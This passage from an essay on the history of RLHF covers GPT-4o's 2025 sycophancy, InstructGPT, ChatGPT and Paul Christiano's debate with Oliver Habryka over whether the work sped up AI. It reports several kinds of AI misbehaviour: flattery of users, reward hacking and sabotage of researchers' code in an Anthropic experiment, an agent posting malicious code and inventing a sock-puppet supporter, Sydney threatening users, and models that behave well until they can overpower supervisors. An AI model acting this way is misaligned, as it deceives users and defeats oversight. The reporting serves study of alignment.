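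The setup may also understate or overstate the damage in ways that are hard to predict. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3 models, so they may have shared blind spots that people don't have, which would hide some of the damage. I trust the general shape of the curves, which also appeared in the 2020 labelers' judgments, much more than any particular number of nats.

### The GPT-4o update

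Something similar may have happened in a widely used product in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

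The checks before release didn't stop it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. They noticed this by using the model, much as the researchers in 2019 and 2020 had caught their problems by reading the outputs themselves. The company released the model anyway because of the good test results, and later called that the wrong decision.

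OpenAI doesn't call this overoptimization, and its account doesn't show whether it was. Evidence of overoptimization would be that users' approval rose and then fell as training continued. OpenAI described users who approved of answers that weren't good for them, which is closer to the robot hand. Reward hacking is a better term because it covers any case where a system earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend, whether the fault lies in a learned reward model, a hand-written formula or the people giving the ratings. Overoptimization of a reward model is one form of it.

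Reward-seeking, by contrast, concerns what a model is trying to do. A reward-seeking model has learned to work out what will earn reward and to aim for that, so its behavior could change if it came to believe that the grading had changed. The summarizer that wrote "pls halp" didn't need to know that a reward model existed, because training had made high-scoring phrases more likely. Gao and colleagues assumed that their models couldn't deliberately manipulate the proxy, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

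## From the experiments to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and the dispute over the effects

By 2020 OpenAI had a method that worked well on one task, summarizing Reddit posts. Christiano later wrote that it had seemed ready for production. Two projects grew out of it. One, led by Ryan Lowe, aimed to use the method in OpenAI's products. It split off into its own team and produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The other took on tasks that people can't easily judge by themselves.

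In 2021 Jeff Wu, Christiano and others at OpenAI used a version of GPT-3 to summarize whole books. Checking a summary of a novel normally means reading the novel, which takes a labeler many hours, so they broke the job into pieces. The model summarized short sections of a book, then summarized those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. A labeler judging a late step compared the new summary with the model's earlier summaries and did not have to read the book. This was a first, modest test of people judging with AI help, the idea behind iterated amplification. The model matched human-written summaries on only about 5% of books. The weakness of the approach is that if the model drops a crucial detail early on, the labelers who judge the later steps never learn about it.

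### InstructGPT

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next token of web pages, not to do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to make it better at following users' instructions. Christiano is one of nine authors marked as primary. According to a note in the paper, he did the work while at OpenAI and had since moved to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded. Lowe and Jan Leike led the team.

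The method was close to the one for summaries, but the prompts were much more varied. Most came from customers using GPT-3 through OpenAI's commercial interface, who wanted stories, answers, summaries and much else. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful outputs. The contractors first wrote their own responses to some of the roughly 13,000 prompts used for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked between four and nine of the models' responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons, since one ranking of nine responses yields 36. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the rankings, then used PPO to fine-tune the language model against it, with a KL penalty as before.

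RLHF made the models worse at some standard language tests. The researchers mostly fixed this by mixing in more training on GPT-3's original task of predicting text, and labelers liked the results just as much.

Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit of RLHF, because GPT-3 does much better when its prompt includes a few examples of following instructions. InstructGPT won 71% of the time against GPT-3 with such a prompt. On tasks where it was supposed to use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It was a little less toxic than GPT-3 but no less biased.

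Ouyang and colleagues also addressed, at least in part, two weaknesses of the 2020 experiment. A second group of labelers, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. The supervised model now imitated responses that paid labelers had written with care, instead of the summaries Reddit users had put under their own posts, and RLHF still beat it. The two methods still didn't get equal resources, since the RLHF models had all of the supervised training and then further training on the rankings.

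### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it had trained the model with RLHF in the same way as InstructGPT, apart from small changes in how it collected the data. One difference was a new set of conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Because ChatGPT learned from these example conversations as well as from people's preferences, it is hard to say how much RLHF contributed.

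Christiano had left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT's release and believed that John Schulman's team built it. Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, where Schulman did his doctorate, wrote that he led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. According to his biography at Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, he led its creation. Schulman was also an author of the InstructGPT and PPO papers. Christiano is therefore connected to ChatGPT through its training method and his former colleagues, rather than through work on the product itself.

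### How much RLHF had to do with it

ChatGPT's success strengthened an old worry. If RLHF had made ChatGPT possible, people trying to make AI safe had helped start a commercial race toward more dangerous AI. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). He argued that researchers learn more about hard alignment problems by building the basic solution and studying how it fails than by predicting the failures in advance. In response to the charge that RLHF had sped up AI, he wrote that it "is just not that important to the bottom line right now," because imitating good examples worked nearly as well.

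Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was baffled to read this so soon after ChatGPT. He argued in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. That was wrong as stated, because OpenAI had also improved the underlying models considerably, as Christiano pointed out. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it served ordinary users directly rather than developers, was easy to try, and came out when hardly anyone outside the field had noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

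Habryka doubted that. He argued that good examples are laborious to write and that RLHF gives a company finer control, particularly over the controversial remarks that had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that examples give finer control than RLHF over what the model does, but conceded that supervised fine-tuning works less well. He thought the earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker.

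Two OpenAI models from 2022 allow a nearly direct test of what RLHF adds to supervised fine-tuning. The company trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003, which it released two days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But text-davinci-002 had learned from "highly scored model samples" as well as human-written examples, according to a Scale AI post quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. Training for both models therefore used people's judgments of outputs, so the small gap between them probably understates what those judgments add to imitation. Other commenters noted that the two models might also have had different training data.

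InstructGPT is better evidence, since its supervised and RLHF versions started from the same models, and it favors RLHF. But the labelers judged which of two answers was better, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about how bad the worst answers are. One commenter guessed that RLHF makes a larger difference to those worst answers.

### The Bing chatbot

A few weeks later, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, seemed to provide an example when it insulted and threatened users in conversations that spread widely. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and relied on supervised training. Habryka argued that, if so, the public had seen the results of the next best method, and they were "economically unviable."

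Sydney was only one chatbot, and outsiders had to infer how it was trained, so its bad behavior can't settle how good a well-made supervised chatbot would have been. Gwern's account of the training was a guess. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained the model badly, and pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither of those was trained with RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted text there for it to find. Habryka accepted that poor data might explain the behavior, though he was skeptical and offered to bet that more supervised training wouldn't fix it.

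Developers' practice since then is stronger evidence. They still routinely train on people's preferences, and they probably wouldn't keep paying for comparisons if imitation worked just as well. But they might pay for even a small advantage, so their practice fits Christiano's "nearly as well" better than it fits the idea that supervised training would have been a full substitute.

### Whether someone else would have done it

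Habryka also denied that RLHF was bound to arrive when it did. ChatGPT appeared more than two years after GPT-3, and by his account the only other lab to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees. He didn't accept Schulman as an independent case either, because he thought Schulman, who cared about safety, might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialization.

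Christiano replied that he had never doubted RLHF would happen. He said Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models because GPT-3 worked so well, and wanted to make useful things, so he would have done this "or something else equally good." Böhm and colleagues' independent version from 2019 supports Christiano's view that others would have had the idea. It is weaker evidence of when a company would have spent the money to turn the idea into a general assistant.

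Another commenter pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it did little harm but also little good. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently matters, and that most of science has its effect by making things happen earlier. That is a fair answer, but it applies to the harm as well. The benefit then depends on how much earlier safety researchers could start on the next problem, and the harm on how much earlier dangerous systems will arrive.

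### Days, weeks or months

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, largely by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called the figure unreasonable. Habryka then explained that he was counting AI investment very broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, and Christiano said that in that case he was probably happy to agree. An extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of that total.

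They still disagreed about the effects of the money. Christiano guessed that AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka expected much of the new money to go directly toward building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people in all areas, and he thought it possible that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. He also worried that companies as large as Microsoft and Google would be less careful than the existing labs and would make regulation harder. Someone else suggested that regulation might instead become easier, because big companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals and a frightened public would want them.

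Both estimates concern the release of ChatGPT, not RLHF itself. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which by his numbers is an acceleration of at least 4 to 8 weeks. In a footnote added long afterward, Christiano wrote that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He put himself among the top 100 people accelerating AI in those years, but not the top 10, and guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. That percentage is consistent with a few days, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

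Christiano complained that if ChatGPT got so much of the credit, and GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and everything else got similar amounts, the shares would add up to far more than the whole. A commenter replied that this can happen without any mistake, because if a company needed both of its founders, each of them made the difference between the company and nothing. So Christiano's objection doesn't refute a large estimate for RLHF. Christiano and Habryka both said their numbers were guesses, and the gap between them comes mostly from how much each thinks history depends on chance. Christiano also explained it this way, saying that he tends to think fundamentals matter more, while Habryka thinks more depends on chance.

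Christiano also questioned whether a delay would have been worth much. He argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then spent faster once they noticed. He compared holding back useful alignment methods to opposing a simpler tax code so that the pain of filing turns people against taxes. His argument depends on a prediction about how people react to surprises. A critic in the comments asked why the world couldn't use the extra time to decide not to rush.

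### Whether it hides problems

Another objection is that RLHF could remove the visible symptoms of a deeper fault and make the fault harder to study, because it trains a model not to do things that look bad, and some bad behavior looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one with deliberately weak supervisors and have stronger ones check the results. He thought RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of the failures worth studying, in which a model misleads or overpowers its supervisors.

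Later work at Anthropic supports both the objection and the reply. According to the paper's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. It then did worse things it hadn't been trained to do, including trying to sabotage the researchers' code. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in tests that resembled chat, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it acted as an agent. Anyone who tested only chat would have thought the problem was solved. The researchers tested both, and their experiment is the sort of deliberate demonstration that Christiano had in mind.

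A related worry is that RLHF gives developers a false sense of security, so they never look for a deeper fix. Christiano thought this assumed too much about what they would otherwise do. He argued that a company that ran into a problem RLHF could fix would use RLHF at that point, or some cruder patch, and that superficial problems rarely push people into deep research. That is a good argument against withholding the method, but it doesn't answer the worry, because a patch can falsely reassure developers no matter who invented it or when it arrived.

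Some critics went further and argued that the whole approach of training AI on people's evaluations can't work, so the first step was in the wrong direction. Christiano agreed that this would be a powerful argument if its premise were true, but he didn't think it was, because the hardest difficulties appear only above human level, nobody knows how far above, and RLHF can still be improved.

### What he conceded

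The argument against his own impact that Christiano found most persuasive concerned the timing of his research plans. He had expected debate, and methods that break a task into parts, to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he underestimated the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the work meant to follow RLHF did poorly on GPT-3 and only began to succeed later. Christiano wrote that, in hindsight, safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that work at a smaller scale. This weakens the case for starting on RLHF early.

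He also thought critics were wrong to focus on RLHF. In his view, the main argument for harm was that people worried about safety had helped to train language models at all. That criticism applies to much more work than RLHF and to many people besides Christiano. His estimate of a few days includes his own part in training language models.

### On OpenAI's board

Since joining the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, Christiano has sat on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as well, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

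In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that developers now use reinforcement learning to train agents to earn as much reward as they can. He said it had long seemed possible in theory that such training would lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents suggested this was no longer just theoretical. He said that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

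In November he gave an example at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a real software project, then invented a supporter to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure."

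Christiano had already said much the same in 2023. In the thread under his post, he wrote that AI systems trained to get high reward would sometimes learn to behave well only until they could overpower their supervisors, and would then seize the reward. A month later he gave a talk titled *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is close to the one he might have given in 2016.

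The training has changed, too. In an interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman said that RLHF for chat "does feel very safe," because the model only has to write a message that a person will like. He added that a model carrying out a long series of actions with tools might have reason to take intermediate steps that make no sense to a person. Christiano's 2026 statement is about agents of that kind. Its warning covers reinforcement learning in general, and RLHF on chat answers is one of the milder cases.

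Christiano's view on slowing AI development seems to have changed. In 2023 he called it unwise to delay AI by declining to make it better at doing what people want, and thought that faster progress later would cancel most of the benefit. By November 2026 he wanted the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft. He told Patel that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but he wouldn't count on any single current approach to control superintelligence. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Christiano had always expected most of the useful safety work to happen once AI systems were close to being dangerous, and he now thinks they are.
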